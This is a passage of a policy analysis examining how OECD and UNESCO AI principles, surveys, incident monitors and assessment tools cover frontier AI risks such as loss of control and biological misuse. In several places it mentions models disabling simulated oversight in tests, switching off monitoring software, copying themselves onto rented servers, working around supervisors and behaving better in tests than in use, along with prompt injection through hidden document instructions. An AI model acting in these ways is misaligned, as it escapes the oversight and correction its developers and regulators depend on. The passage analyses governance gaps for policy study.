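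This last duty could be very demanding. Some models have disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests, so a strict reader of 1.4(b) would want evidence that the mechanism still works when the model acts against it. The duty may be impossible to meet after an open-weight model is released, because nobody can recall it. A strict reader could therefore see 1.4(b) as an argument against openly releasing any model that might cause undue harm.

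The company's lawyers could read the same clause much more loosely. It requires mechanisms only "as appropriate" and does not specify who must provide them, whereas 1.5 addresses AI actors directly. The Recommendation does not define "undue harm" or "unreasonable" risk, or specify which tests a developer should run and what result should stop a release. A company that could switch off a dangerous model would satisfy the wording of 1.4(b) even if it chose to keep the model running, although it might then breach the general principle on safety.

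The company would have no duty to report its test results to a government or to the OECD, and no outside body would check its claims. Under Article 3 of the OECD treaty, member governments agree to give the organisation the information it needs for its tasks, but many of them do not have the test results themselves.

Some of this vagueness is normal in a set of principles. The drafters wanted a text that would last, and detailed tests for the AI systems of 2019 would have been out of date by 2024. Every member also had to agree, which probably encouraged soft wording, since a government that disliked a firm duty could accept it more easily with "as appropriate" attached. Governments can fill the gaps through their own laws, but some Adherents found the principles hard to turn into practical measures and so asked the OECD for more detailed guidance.

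### What governments told the OECD in 2024

In December 2023 the OECD sent a questionnaire to the government delegates in its working party on AI governance. It included questions about advanced AI from an earlier survey of G7 members. One asked respondents to choose, from a ready-made list, the top five risks that generative AI presents "to achieving national and regional goals". Another asked them to choose the top five opportunities, also from a list.

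The 2024 report found that most Adherents saw disinformation and threats to cybersecurity as the main risks, and that most also saw worsening bias and risks to safety as major. Productivity gains ranked first among the opportunities. The chart of opportunities covers 17 of the 46 Adherents, but the chart of risks covers only seven.

Seven answers are too few to describe the opinion of 46 governments. If four of the seven had chosen cyber threats, for instance, that would count as "most". Even if the seven were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval would put the number of all 46 Adherents with that view between about 10 and about 40. The sample was probably not random, because governments with a strong interest in the subject, or with more staff, may have been more likely to reply.

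The question would have been flawed even if every Adherent had replied. A government that worries about human extinction might hesitate to call it a risk to "national and regional goals", a phrase that suggests obstacles to a development plan. The ready-made list of risks also steered the answers, although three Adherents added their own, including threats to security and to democratic processes. The survey therefore does not show whether governments considered loss of control important.

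The written comments are more informative about individual governments but just as unrepresentative. One Adherent thought more work might be needed to assess how effective the principles are, particularly against risks from frontier systems, and called for additional standards and ways to check that systems are safe. Several others doubted that principles would be enough without regulation. The replies also included a suggestion to assess whether the principles apply well to frontier models.

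The report concluded that the Recommendation was "fit for purpose overall" but needed updates. The committee that proposed the Recommendation was also responsible for the report, through its working party on AI governance. The conclusion may still be right, and the committee did propose substantive changes. But it had less reason than an outside reviewer to ask whether a standard built around trust was right for frontier AI.

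### The review clock

The 2019 text required a report to the Council within five years and "regularly thereafter". The 2024 revision requires the next report by May 2029 and later ones at least every ten years. The committee could therefore meet its duty by reporting in 2029 and again in 2039.

AI has been moving much faster than that. If training costs kept growing at their recent rate, the most expensive models would cost more than 500 times as much after five years. Investors may not be able to sustain the trend for that long, and cost is only a rough measure of progress because models do not improve in proportion to their cost. But during the first review period, between the adoption of the Recommendation and the 2024 report, general-purpose models went from a research subject to a product that millions of people used.

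The time a new ability takes to spread is perhaps an even better comparison. If a dangerous ability appeared in a closed model soon after a review, and open-weight models still lagged closed ones by less than a year, anyone might be able to download a model with the same ability about four years before the next review.

These dates are deadlines, so the OECD can act earlier. Its members changed the definition of an AI system in 2023, before the first five-year report was ready, and the committee also reviewed progress in 2021 and 2023. The committee can issue practical guidance at any time without reopening the Recommendation. An early revision, however, requires members to want one and all of them to agree on the wording. The sudden success of ChatGPT and the attention around the Bletchley summit helped bring about the 2024 revision. A worrying result in a company's internal tests might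 create no such pressure, because most governments would never hear of it.

### How the definition reached binding law

Other institutions have put the Recommendation's definition of an AI system into binding law, which is the strongest evidence that the Recommendation has had practical effect. The European Union used the 2023 version in its AI Act, which binds companies that sell AI systems in the EU. The Council of Europe used it in its treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which binds the states that join it. The 2024 report also found that the United States' standards agency had used an OECD system for classifying AI, and that Israel and the United Kingdom had drawn on the OECD principles in writing their own.

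The OECD gained this influence because of its economic purpose. A company that sells the same system in several countries has lower costs if those countries agree on what counts as AI, and the 2024 report described making national rules compatible as a core part of the OECD's mandate. Governments can also agree on a definition more easily than on a set of obligations. The European Union and the United States could use related OECD concepts while disagreeing about how strictly to regulate AI.

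A common definition of AI helps to a limited extent with frontier risks. With one in place, a developer cannot as easily argue that its model is AI in one country and ordinary software in another, and governments have a shared starting point if they later agree on stricter rules. But a definition determines only which systems a law covers, and legislators must still decide what their developers have to do. The European Union's toughest duties for frontier developers apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a category its legislators had to define themselves.

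## How far OECD work reaches frontier developers

The OECD was founded to promote growth, but it was studying whether AI could threaten humanity before most governments took an interest. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, it held an expert workshop on future risks from AI. OECD (2023) listed a related OECD project called "Anticipating and Managing Emerging Global Existential Risks". An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects.

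Since then the OECD has asked experts about AI's future, collected reports of harm and published companies' own accounts of how they manage risks. This work needs little legal authority, so the limits of the OECD's work on frontier AI come mostly from weak instruments, inconsistent framing and poor access to the facts.

### The Expert Group on AI Futures

The OECD announced its Expert Group on AI Futures in July 2023. The co-chairs were Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM and German government official Michael Schönstein. The OECD set terms for the group that include best practices in AI safety and the possible arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as AI that could exceed human intelligence across a broad range of activities. In the terms, the OECD also states that most experts want governments to plan for AGI and reduce its risks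 well before anyone develops it.

The group had a suitable framing from the start but little authority. It sits below a working party, a committee and the Council, and its members advise the OECD informally. Members were to meet for 90 minutes every six to eight weeks, usually online.

In August 2023 the OECD began surveying the group on 131 candidate items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 "solutions". By June 2024 the OECD was reporting 125 items that the group had identified after a year of research, discussion and voting: 38 risks, 21 benefits and 66 policy options. OECD staff probably merged or dropped a few overlapping items in between.

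Experts scored each item from 0 to 10 for importance and for actionability. Importance reflected how large an effect would be and how likely it was. Actionability reflected how much "a group of like-minded countries" could achieve if the political will existed. The staff also calculated how far the experts disagreed.

The wording of the actionability scale suited the OECD's membership. Even a grave danger might score low if governments could reduce it only with China's help. A low score could keep a danger out of the staff's first sketches of good and bad futures, which drew on items that ranked in the top fifth for importance and the top half for actionability. Some experts asked the OECD to explain that a low actionability score did not mean low priority. The bad futures still included a lack of governance of high-risk models and an international race to the bottom on safety.

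### Where loss of control stands among the ten risks

In November 2024 the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* reduced the long list to ten priority risks. A post on the OECD's AI website, the OECD's *AI's potential futures*, gives them in this order:

1. sophisticated cyber threats
2. manipulation and disinformation
3. competitive races between developers
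4. misaligned objectives
5. excessive concentration of power
6. incidents and disasters in critical systems
7. invasive surveillance
8. governments' inability to keep up
9. opaque systems that nobody can hold to account
10. worsening inequality

The post lists cyberattacks first but has no separate entries for biological and chemical weapons or for loss of control. The closest entry to loss of control is misaligned objectives, which covers AI systems whose goals differ from what people intended. The post's example is a program that screens job applications and repeats past discrimination. An official who read only that example might think better hiring data would solve the problem, but the post adds that misalignment could have "possible catastrophic consequences" as systems become more autonomous.

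The OECD was more direct in a separate publication. It reported that some experts think humans could lose control of AGI and that others dispute whether AGI is plausible.

The group was divided over loss of control, which may explain why the subject did not get its own entry. In June 2024 the co-chairs and OECD staff cited it as an example of a disagreement where the group could help policymakers understand both sides. Some members wanted a separate programme of work on AGI and asked what governments would do if it arrived by 2027. Others thought AGI already received too much attention, and one said that big companies often drove the discussion to attract funding.

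Averaging survey scores tends to lower the ranking of such a risk. Suppose half the experts give loss of control a 10 for importance and the other half give it a 2. Its average is 6, so it would rank below a risk that everyone rates at 7, even though half the experts consider it the most important issue. The OECD's measure of disagreement would show this split, but a list of ten headings does not.

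By November 2024 the group was turning to scenarios. Daniel Faggella, who runs the research company Emerj and attended that month's meeting, wrote on the company's website that most participants hesitated to make loss of human control a near-term focus. This is one attendee's impression, and the OECD's summary of the meeting does not mention the subject.

Participants at the same meeting discussed a question much closer to developers' decisions, namely the thresholds of computing power, capability or risk at which a developer or a government should act. OECD (2025) described a survey on these thresholds, answered by 166 members of the OECD's expert network and 45 participants in a public consultation. Respondents broadly agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and they wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and authorities could enforce. They disagreed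 about what should happen when a model crosses one, and said that reliable ways to measure risks and capabilities were lacking.

The OECD's AI Recommendation leaves these matters open. The survey could have been a first step towards addressing them, but a survey of experts does not commit any government to act. Member governments were separately reviewing the proposals for 2025, which included "red lines" in high-risk industries and ways to design safer systems.

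### Four scenarios for 2030

The group's turn to scenarios led to a working paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). It sets out four broad paths for AI, based on published research, interviews with nine experts and projections of past trends.

| Scenario | Leading AI systems in 2030 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but with reliability problems | Give detailed prompts and context, and review the work |
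| Progress slows | Do clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days | Define the tasks and review important decisions |
| Progress continues | Do many professional computer tasks that might take a person a month | Set general directions and limits |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at most or all cognitive tasks | Work with the systems where necessary |

The accelerating progress scenario has two variants, AGI and superintelligence. In the superintelligence variant, AI systems outperform the most capable people at most or all tasks.

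For this scenario, Hobbs and colleagues assumed that the length of task AI can complete would keep doubling, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling took seven months, the length would double about fifteen times between October 2025 and June 2030, compared with eight times at a constant pace. AI could then complete tasks more than 100 times longer than it could without the acceleration.

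The interviewed experts mostly expected progress to slow or continue, but all of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence could not rule out any of the scenarios, and did not assign them probabilities. That is a reasonable response to deep uncertainty, but it leaves governments with a hard choice, because a finance ministry might treat a 1% chance of superintelligence by 2030 very differently from a 20% chance, and the paper is compatible with both. In 2024 the OECD had also started an experimental forecasting exercise with the company Hypermind, intended to produce probabilities and to compare experts' forecasts with those of people with good forecasting records.

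The scenarios describe AI capabilities, which Hobbs and colleagues rated in each one on nine OECD indicators, such as language, problem solving and robotic intelligence, with 5 as roughly human level. None of the indicators measures whether people can correct or stop a system. In the accelerating scenario, AI systems work autonomously towards broad strategic goals and revise them when circumstances change. These are some of the abilities a system would need for humans to lose control of it, but a government worried about that risk would also need to know whether the systems had a propensity to misuse them and what could stop them.

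In a disclaimer, Hobbs and colleagues warn readers not to treat the paper as the official position of the OECD or its member countries. Officials from nine delegations, including those of the United Kingdom, India and Brazil, contributed to the work, and the Expert Group on AI Futures reviewed the scenarios. But governments did not have to agree on each sentence, which they must do for a Recommendation.

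The disclaimer lets the staff publish claims that some members might reject. If all members had to approve a statement that superintelligence by 2030 is plausible, a single sceptical government could remove it. The disclaimer also gives the paper less authority, because when one delegate cites it in a debate, another can reply that their government never accepted it. Rossi had outlined this trade-off to the expert group in June 2024, when she suggested formal publications for subjects that needed the full support of members, and working papers or blog posts for more exploratory material.

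The OECD also had little inside information for this work. The nine interviewees came from universities and the UK's AI Security Institute, and none worked for a frontier developer. Hobbs and colleagues used information available up to October 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. If the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months, it grew by about half in those four months.

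### What an incident monitor can see

The OECD launched a public monitor of AI incidents in November 2023, now called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Software searches news articles for cases where AI has caused or might cause harm, and groups articles about the same event into a single entry. This method is cheap and quick and doesn't require companies to cooperate, but it covers only cases reported in the news. The OECD also analyses the results, and the economics index RePEc lists a 2026 OECD paper titled *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*.

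In 2024 the OECD published definitions so that governments could count the same things.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AI incident | An event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment |
| Serious AI incident | An incident with graver results, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
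| AI hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to an incident |
| Serious AI hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster |
| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope |

These definitions cover frontier risks much better than the monitor does. If a company's unreleased model switched off the software that watches it, and engineers stopped the model an hour later before anyone was hurt, the event would be a hazard rather than an incident. It could even be a serious hazard, because it happened during development and could plausibly have led to harm. But the monitor would have no entry for it unless the company published an account or an employee spoke to a journalist. The monitor would likewise miss a test in which a model gave correct advice on altering a virus.

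Press reports are more useful for common harms that strangers can observe, such as fraud with cloned voices. Even there, a rising count could mean that AI is causing more harm, that more people are using it or that editors have become more interested. For rare catastrophes, near misses are the most valuable data, but companies have the most reason to keep them quiet. Aviation safety agencies learn about near misses because pilots and airlines report them, and journalists would hear of very few on their own.

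In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents. Its 29 items, seven of them mandatory for a complete report, cover details such as what happened, who was harmed and what the system was doing. If several countries used it, their authorities could compare cases and notice when the same model had caused incidents in more than one country.

The framework is a form that the OECD cannot require anyone to complete, though a government could do so by law. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, but it defines these by harm that has occurred, so most near misses are not covered. A law that used the OECD's definition of a serious hazard would cover more of what happens inside the laboratory. It would also need to protect companies that report honestly, since a developer that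 expects a fine for every near miss has good reason not to look for them.

### The Hiroshima reports

The OECD's most direct contact with frontier developers began with a request from the G7. OECD (2023) reported that the G7 had asked the organisation to contribute to the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks named after the host city of the group's 2023 summit. On 31 May, less than two weeks after the summit, the OECD held an expert roundtable on generative AI under this mandate.

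In October 2023 the G7 adopted a voluntary code of conduct under which organisations that develop advanced AI should assess risks before and after release. Its examples include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. These examples match frontier risks much more closely than the list in the OECD's own Recommendation does. The OECD thus gained a better way to describe frontier risks from governments that were nearly all members already, without any change to its treaty.

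The G7 then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies follow the code. After a pilot in 2024, the OECD opened a reporting framework in February 2025, in the form of a seven-part questionnaire. Companies describe how they identify and manage risks, protect their models from theft, publish information about them and respond to incidents. Other questions cover internal governance, the labelling of AI-generated content, safety research and benefits to society. The OECD publishes the answers on a website.

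Twenty organisations had reported by the time of the OECD's first analysis in September 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers had not reported. Many of the organisations that reported were not building frontier models, so the total is a misleading measure of how much of the frontier the framework covers.

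OECD analysts found that the organisations combined technical tests, attempts to break their own systems and advice from outside experts. Large technology companies generally described more advanced practices than smaller ones. Tools for marking AI-generated content were still at an early stage at most organisations. These findings reflect only what companies chose to describe, and the companies that volunteered may well be more careful than those that did not.

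Reporting is voluntary, and the OECD does not verify the answers. Two developers could both write that they test for biological misuse before release, even if one employs virologists for a month and the other runs a few hundred automated questions over a weekend. The framework encourages detail, but neither developer has to publish the results for a particular model or state which result would have stopped its release.

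A published answer still has some value because employees can compare it with what they see at work, and investors can ask why a competitor's answer is more precise. Where consumer law allows, an authority might also treat a false statement as deception. These checks can expose broken promises, but they are much less useful when a company has promised very little.

The framework remained in use in 2026. In July the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page listed a post by Paula Goldman of Salesforce on how the framework could reduce fragmentation in AI governance. A company that sells in many countries would prefer one questionnaire to ten. Saving that work is a sensible reason to take part, and it may attract firms that would ignore an appeal about catastrophe. It also gives them a reason to resist harder questions, because a longer and more intrusive form would save them less work.

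### Due diligence for AI companies

The OECD's 2026 *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* applies to companies that develop, supply or use AI, and it covers their conduct as well as their reporting. It builds on the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, in which governments recommend standards of conduct to companies. Due diligence means that a company adopts suitable policies, looks for harms that it might cause or contribute to, and acts to prevent them. It should then check whether its measures work, tell the public about them and help to repair any damage.

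The Guidelines are voluntary for companies, but they come with an unusual complaints system. A binding OECD decision requires each government that accepts the Guidelines to maintain a National Contact Point, an office that hears complaints about companies. A trade union or campaign group could argue, for example, that a developer had released a model without properly checking it for dangerous abilities. The office could offer mediation and then publish a statement, but it could not order the developer to withdraw the model or hand over its test results.

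Such a case could embarrass a company and influence its later conduct, but it would come too late to prevent a sudden catastrophe, because complainants must first learn that something is wrong and the process then often takes a year or more. The method also grew out of cases such as unsafe factories, where a company can identify the workers at risk and compensate them if prevention fails. Nobody can identify in advance the victims of a pathogen that a stranger makes with a model's help, and the damage from a strict loss of control would be permanent, so it could not be repaired.

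Investors and large customers may give the guidance more force. A bank that buys access to a model could make following this voluntary guidance a term of its contract with the developer. But a customer mainly wants protection from harm to its own business, so it might ask many questions about data leaks and few about biological risks.

### Who takes part, and what they pay for

In July 2024, the OECD merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments formed in 2020 to support research and practical projects. The combined partnership kept the GPAI name. The merger brought in states outside the OECD, including India and Brazil, which now take part in the OECD's AI work on an equal footing with its members. The delegations that Hobbs and colleagues thanked in February 2026 included Saudi Arabia, which is also outside the OECD.

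China remains outside the partnership. This matters little for scenario papers, which can draw on published Chinese research and test results, but much more for thresholds and company reports. If a threshold bound only American and European developers, development of a dangerous capability might shift to another country, or companies would at least have a strong argument against accepting the threshold. If China joined, the partnership would cover nearly all leading developers, but governments that distrust each other would have to agree on questions about security and might settle for a vaguer questionnaire.

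US membership in the OECD does not give the organization access to American models. The US government could share what it learns from companies, but it would have to consider trade secrets and national security before telling the 37 other member governments.

The OECD's recent publications suggest that governments mostly want help with more familiar economic questions. In November 2026 the OECD released a large report on the digital economy. The report found that 20% of enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, compared with 52% of large ones, according to the Emirates news agency WAM's *AI adoption accelerates across OECD; major gaps persist among businesses and generations* (2026). OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann said that adoption had to spread to firms of every size. The OECD's 2026 AI papers cover the gains from trade and the supervision of AI in finance, as well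 as the scenarios for 2030 and AI agents. In October the OECD added the proceedings of a Madrid conference on AI in healthcare.

These subjects are worthwhile and follow from the OECD's mandate, but they compete with frontier risks for the same staff and money. Of those risks, cybersecurity probably has the best chance of getting more of both, because it already ranked second among digital policy priorities in 2025, its highest position in a decade. An official can ask for funds to study AI-assisted attacks on banks without first persuading colleagues that loss of control is plausible.

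## UNESCO's ethical approach to AI

UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. It covers many more subjects than the OECD principles, from endangered languages to the legal status of machines, and a few passages come close to addressing the problem of losing control over AI systems. UNESCO's staff then developed two assessment tools to put the recommendation into practice, one for countries and one for individual AI systems.

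### A mandate for peace through schools and science

The governments that founded UNESCO in London in November 1945 wrote in the preamble to its founding treaty that wars begin in people's minds. Under Article I of the treaty, whose latest edition is UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), the organisation's purpose is to contribute to "peace and security" by getting countries to work together in education, science and culture. This cooperation should strengthen respect for justice, the rule of law and human rights. The article also mentions mass communication and the free flow of ideas, and UNESCO now treats communication and information as a fourth field.

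The words "peace and security" in Article I of UNESCO's constitution could support an argument for work on frontier AI, but the article also fixes the means UNESCO may use. Under the nuclear weapons opinion of 1996, a threat to an agency's aims does not add to its functions. UNESCO could certainly advise universities on how biologists should handle models that give dangerous advice. It would have a much weaker claim to decide which models a company may release.

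Article I also bars UNESCO from intervening in matters "essentially within [member states'] domestic jurisdiction". The stated reason is to protect members' cultures and education systems, so a government would have to interpret the clause very broadly to shield an AI company, especially if the harm could cross borders. The clause rarely matters in practice, because UNESCO has no power to inspect companies and usually advises a country at its government's request.

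### How bioethics led to AI ethics

Article I of UNESCO's constitution does not mention ethics. UNESCO built its claim to work on ethics through decades of practice, beginning with an international committee on bioethics in 1993 and a commission on the ethics of science and technology (COMEST) in 1998. In 1997 its members adopted a declaration on the human genome, which named reproductive cloning as a practice contrary to human dignity that states should not permit. A broader declaration on bioethics followed in 2005, and texts on climate ethics and on scientific researchers in 2017.

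Settled practice of this kind, which the WHO lacked in the nuclear weapons case, gave UNESCO a good legal claim to work on AI ethics. COMEST published a preliminary study in 2019, and that November UNESCO's members asked the Director-General to prepare a recommendation. Japanese funding also helped. UNESCO's *Toward a draft text of a recommendation* acknowledges that Japan paid for the document and for the drafting work that followed.

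UNESCO drafted its Recommendation quickly for an intergovernmental text. According to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the Director-General set up an expert group in March 2020. The group had to work online because of the pandemic and had a first version by the beginning of May. Governments then negotiated the wording and adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT.

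*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*, a page on the site of UNESCO's New Zealand commission, credits UNESCO with a "unique mandate" and "the first-ever global standard on AI ethics". The claim to be first depends on the word "global", since the OECD had adopted its own standard two years earlier with far fewer states. The claim to a unique mandate is harder to defend, because the Council of Europe also works on AI and human rights, and the WHO works on AI ethics in medicine.

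UNESCO's 1997 declaration on future generations comes closer to addressing the gravest frontier risks than anything in the AI Recommendation. It states that people alive today should strive to ensure the "maintenance and perpetuation of humankind". The AI Recommendation lists this declaration in its preamble, and one of its objectives is to safeguard the interests of present and future generations. UNESCO's members could therefore have drawn on the organization's earlier work to address human survival in the Recommendation.

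### What a recommendation requires of governments

UNESCO's General Conference, in which every member has one vote, can adopt a recommendation by a simple majority. A convention needs a two-thirds majority and binds only the states that later join it. For AI, the members chose a recommendation, which they apply "on a voluntary basis".

Although the recommendation is voluntary, the treaty gives members two duties. Each member must submit the text to its competent authorities, meaning those with the power to act on it, within a year of the end of the session, and must report to the General Conference on what it has done. A government may still decide to do nothing further. A ministry could circulate the document, report that existing privacy law already covers most of it, and face no penalty.

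UNESCO's 193 members adopted the text in 2021 without the United States, which has more leading AI developers than any other country. The United States had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and did not rejoin until July 2023. China was a member throughout.

### The scope of the 2021 text

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has 141 numbered paragraphs. It first sets out four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity, and peaceful and just societies. It then lists ten principles that make these values more concrete and eleven policy areas that turn them into tasks for governments.

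Paragraph 1 limits the text to ethical issues "to the extent that they are within UNESCO's mandate", but the members interpreted this generously. The policy areas cover labour markets, health care, gender and the environment as well as UNESCO's own four fields. The list of ethical issues in paragraph 2 includes security, policing and "dual use" technology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. A government that accepted a UNESCO chapter on retraining workers would struggle to argue that the misuse of AI in biology lies outside the mandate.

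The members also declined to define AI, reasoning that any single definition would have to change with the technology. They instead described AI systems as ones that process information in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour, typically including reasoning, learning, planning or control. That description fits today's frontier models without amendment, whereas the OECD had to change its definition in 2023. But legislators cannot easily copy such a loose description, which may be one reason the EU turned to the OECD's wording.

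Paragraph 2 also includes research, design and development in an AI system's life cycle. UNESCO's principles, like the OECD's, therefore apply to a model that a company is still training or using only internally.

### The passages closest to frontier risks

Under the principle of proportionality, anyone who chooses an AI method should be able to show that it suits a legitimate aim and goes no further than the aim requires. A city council could use this test to decide whether a library needs face recognition at its entrance. The test is hard to apply to a frontier model, which has no single purpose. The council might conclude that such a model is excessive for sorting letters, but that would not answer whether the developer should have built it.

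Paragraph 25 calls for risk assessment wherever AI might harm people, communities or society, and for measures "to preclude the occurrence of such harm". This plainly covers AI help with a biological weapon, but read literally it also covers almost every use of AI, since nearly any system could hurt someone. It sets no threshold, so governments have to decide for themselves how much risk is too much.

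The members were bolder about the environment. In paragraph 86, they called for evidence that an AI application will have its intended effect or that its safeguards justify using it. Without such evidence, "the precautionary principle must be favoured". If governments applied that rule to frontier models, developers would have to show that their safeguards work before releasing a model. But the rule appears in a chapter on carbon footprints and ecosystems, so few readers would think to apply it to biological weapons.

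Paragraph 26 provides for "final human determination" where a decision's effects are understood to be irreversible or where it may involve life and death. Paragraph 36 allows people to cede control to AI systems in limited contexts, but as a rule not over life and death decisions. These clauses suit a hospital that uses software to rank patients for transplants. They are less useful when a company is about to release a powerful open-weight model. The release is irreversible, but executives already make that decision, so even a reckless release would satisfy the requirement of human determination. Loss of control could also develop through many small permissions, such as access to email and then to a payment account, none of which looks irreversible when it is granted.

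Paragraph 68 rules out legal personality for AI systems, so a system could not own property, sign contracts or be liable for damage in its own name. The purpose is to keep people and companies responsible. There may also be a small safety benefit, because a system could not lawfully acquire its own money or servers without a human partner. It could still acquire them by fraud, and the rule would not stop a system that was already out of control.

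The most promising passage for frontier safety is paragraph 64, which calls on governments and international organisations to lead in ensuring that AI is safe and to develop standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency". A test for dangerous biological knowledge, with a pass mark, would be such a standard. But the members did not assign this work to UNESCO or any other body in particular. The tasks they gave UNESCO, in paragraphs 49 and 131, are mostly to write assessment methods, train officials and collect good practice. It was therefore much easier for UNESCO's staff to find a mandate for questionnaires in the Recommendation than one for safety testing, though an attentive reader could find both.

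### From control to dignity

UNESCO's text contains one long-term warning. Paragraph 2 states that AI systems "could challenge humans' special sense of experience and agency" and connects this with concerns about self-understanding, autonomy, worth and dignity. "Agency" here refers to people's sense that they direct their own actions. Researchers who study loss of control usually use the word to mean an AI system's ability to pursue a goal over many steps.

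Loss of control over an AI system and harm to people's self-understanding can occur separately. For example, a school might replace most of its teachers with an AI tutor that the head can switch off at any time. The head keeps control, but the teachers may feel worthless and the pupils may stop thinking for themselves. If a model instead copied itself onto rented servers without anyone noticing, its developer would have lost control of it, though nobody's self-understanding would have changed yet. An official who had learned about AI from UNESCO's Recommendation would have good questions to ask at the school, but would probably not be looking for the second problem.

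UNESCO's human rights frame provides grounds for condemning an AI catastrophe. Any catastrophe would violate the right to life, and a world run by machines would also violate paragraph 14, which states that AI should never harm or subordinate any person or community. But to foresee a catastrophe, officials need to know what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold, and the concept of dignity doesn't help them with that.

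In a 2003 editorial, *Dignity is a useless concept*, the bioethicist Ruth Macklin had made the more general complaint that in medical ethics the word adds nothing to respect for persons and their autonomy, and often serves as a slogan. Her criticism applies quite well to loss of control, where asking whether anyone can still stop a system is clearer than asking whether it respects human dignity. Dignity has been useful in diplomacy, however, because governments with different religions and philosophies can all accept it. It has also supported firm prohibitions, as with cloning in 1997. Under paragraph 26 of the AI text, nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. UNESCO's members could add a prohibition on systems that no one can shut down.

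UNESCO's advice on how to talk about AI may also make the risk harder to see. Its *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) cites a system whose language perpetuates "the common misconception that AI systems have agency" as an example of harm to public understanding. The concern is legitimate, since a chatbot that talks about its feelings can mislead people, and a company might blame its software for choices the company made. But a system can pursue a goal in a harmful way without having feelings. An official who has learned that AI agency is a misconception may not ask whether a system could work around the people supervising it.

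### Assessing a country

UNESCO launched early versions of its two tools in Prague in December 2022. Governments can use the first, the *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), to find out how well prepared they are to manage AI ethically.

A country begins by forming a team from the government, universities, civil society and companies, together with UNESCO staff. An independent consultant or research organisation then works through a long questionnaire and fills in some answers from existing international statistics. The questions fall into five areas:

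- law and regulation
- society and culture
- science and education
- the economy
- technology and infrastructure

Officials must state, for example, whether the country has an AI strategy, whether the strategy has a budget, and whether it requires impact assessments before deployment in certain fields. The result is a country report and a plan for improvement. UNESCO shares the findings so governments can learn from each other, but it does not rank countries.

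The questionnaire's headings include data protection, procurement, online safety and computing capacity. None of them covers testing models for dangerous abilities or responding to an emergency caused by AI. A country could therefore do well on it with no official who could interpret a developer's safety tests. This matters less for a government writing its first AI policy, the kind of government the method suits best.

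By 2024 UNESCO was reporting work with more than 50 countries, including some that had not finished their assessments. Chile was the first to complete one, and its recommendations included updating the country's data protection law. In May 2024 the Chilean government revised its national AI policy and sent Congress a bill to regulate AI according to risk. UNESCO has presented these steps as a result of its advice, but the assessment was probably one influence among several, since Chile had already published an AI policy in 2021 and the European Union was finishing its own risk-based law.

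### Assessing a system

The second tool, the UNESCO impact assessment, is mainly for officials who buy AI systems, although developers can use it too. Buyers first describe the system and its purpose. They explain why they need AI and whether a simpler method would do, and confirm that the system will not carry out social scoring or mass surveillance. They also decide who is responsible for the system and which affected groups to consult.

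The team then works through seven sections based on the Recommendation's principles, such as safety, fairness, privacy and human oversight. Each section has questions about safeguards and a table for possible harms. For each harm, the team estimates its gravity (from "moderate/minor" to "catastrophic"), who would suffer and for how long, how far the damage could be repaired, and how likely it is. The team also states which extreme cases would require stopping the system immediately. UNESCO wants teams to return to the form after deployment and encourages governments to publish it.

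### A frontier model put through the assessment

Suppose a health ministry wants to buy access to a frontier model so that staff in its public laboratories can summarise research, plan experiments and write software. After testing the model, the developer could not rule out that it would help a novice make a biological weapon, so it added safeguards.

The form would be useful from the start because the ministry would have to explain why it needs such a powerful model, and might discover that a narrower one could handle most of the tasks. The ministry would also record that it depends on a model someone else built and list the risks that follow. The sample entry for this list is a language model that reproduces biases in its training data, so a hurried official might well list only bias.

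Questions 2.3.1 and 2.3.2 cover whether other actors could adapt the system for social scoring and mass surveillance, respectively. These are the form's clearest questions about deliberate misuse, and it has no equivalent questions about pathogens or malicious software. The safety section covers attackers who tamper with the model or its data, but barely covers people who use a working model to attack someone else.

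| Danger | Most relevant part of the form | Would the team find it? |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor follows wrong advice and a patient dies | Life and death decisions; over-reliance | Yes |
| Hidden instructions in a document take over the model | Protection from manipulation | Yes |
| An employee seeks help with a pathogen | Open table of possible harms | Only if someone on the team thinks of it |
| A stranger uses the same model to attack another country | "Unexpected" affected parties | Probably not |
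| The model works around its supervisors | Power to override; staff able to question decisions | Partly |
| The model behaves better in tests than in use | Testing before and after deployment | Only if the testers look for this |
| An accident happens at the developer before the sale | None | No |

A careful team has a good chance of going further with the open table. UNESCO's guidance encourages teams to brainstorm about extreme and unlikely scenarios, and someone with a background in virology might raise the pathogen. The team could then rate its gravity as catastrophic, its remediability as very low and its likelihood as low. But the form has no rule for combining these ratings and no score at which the ministry must abandon the purchase, so the most serious risk in the assessment could end up as one line among dozens.

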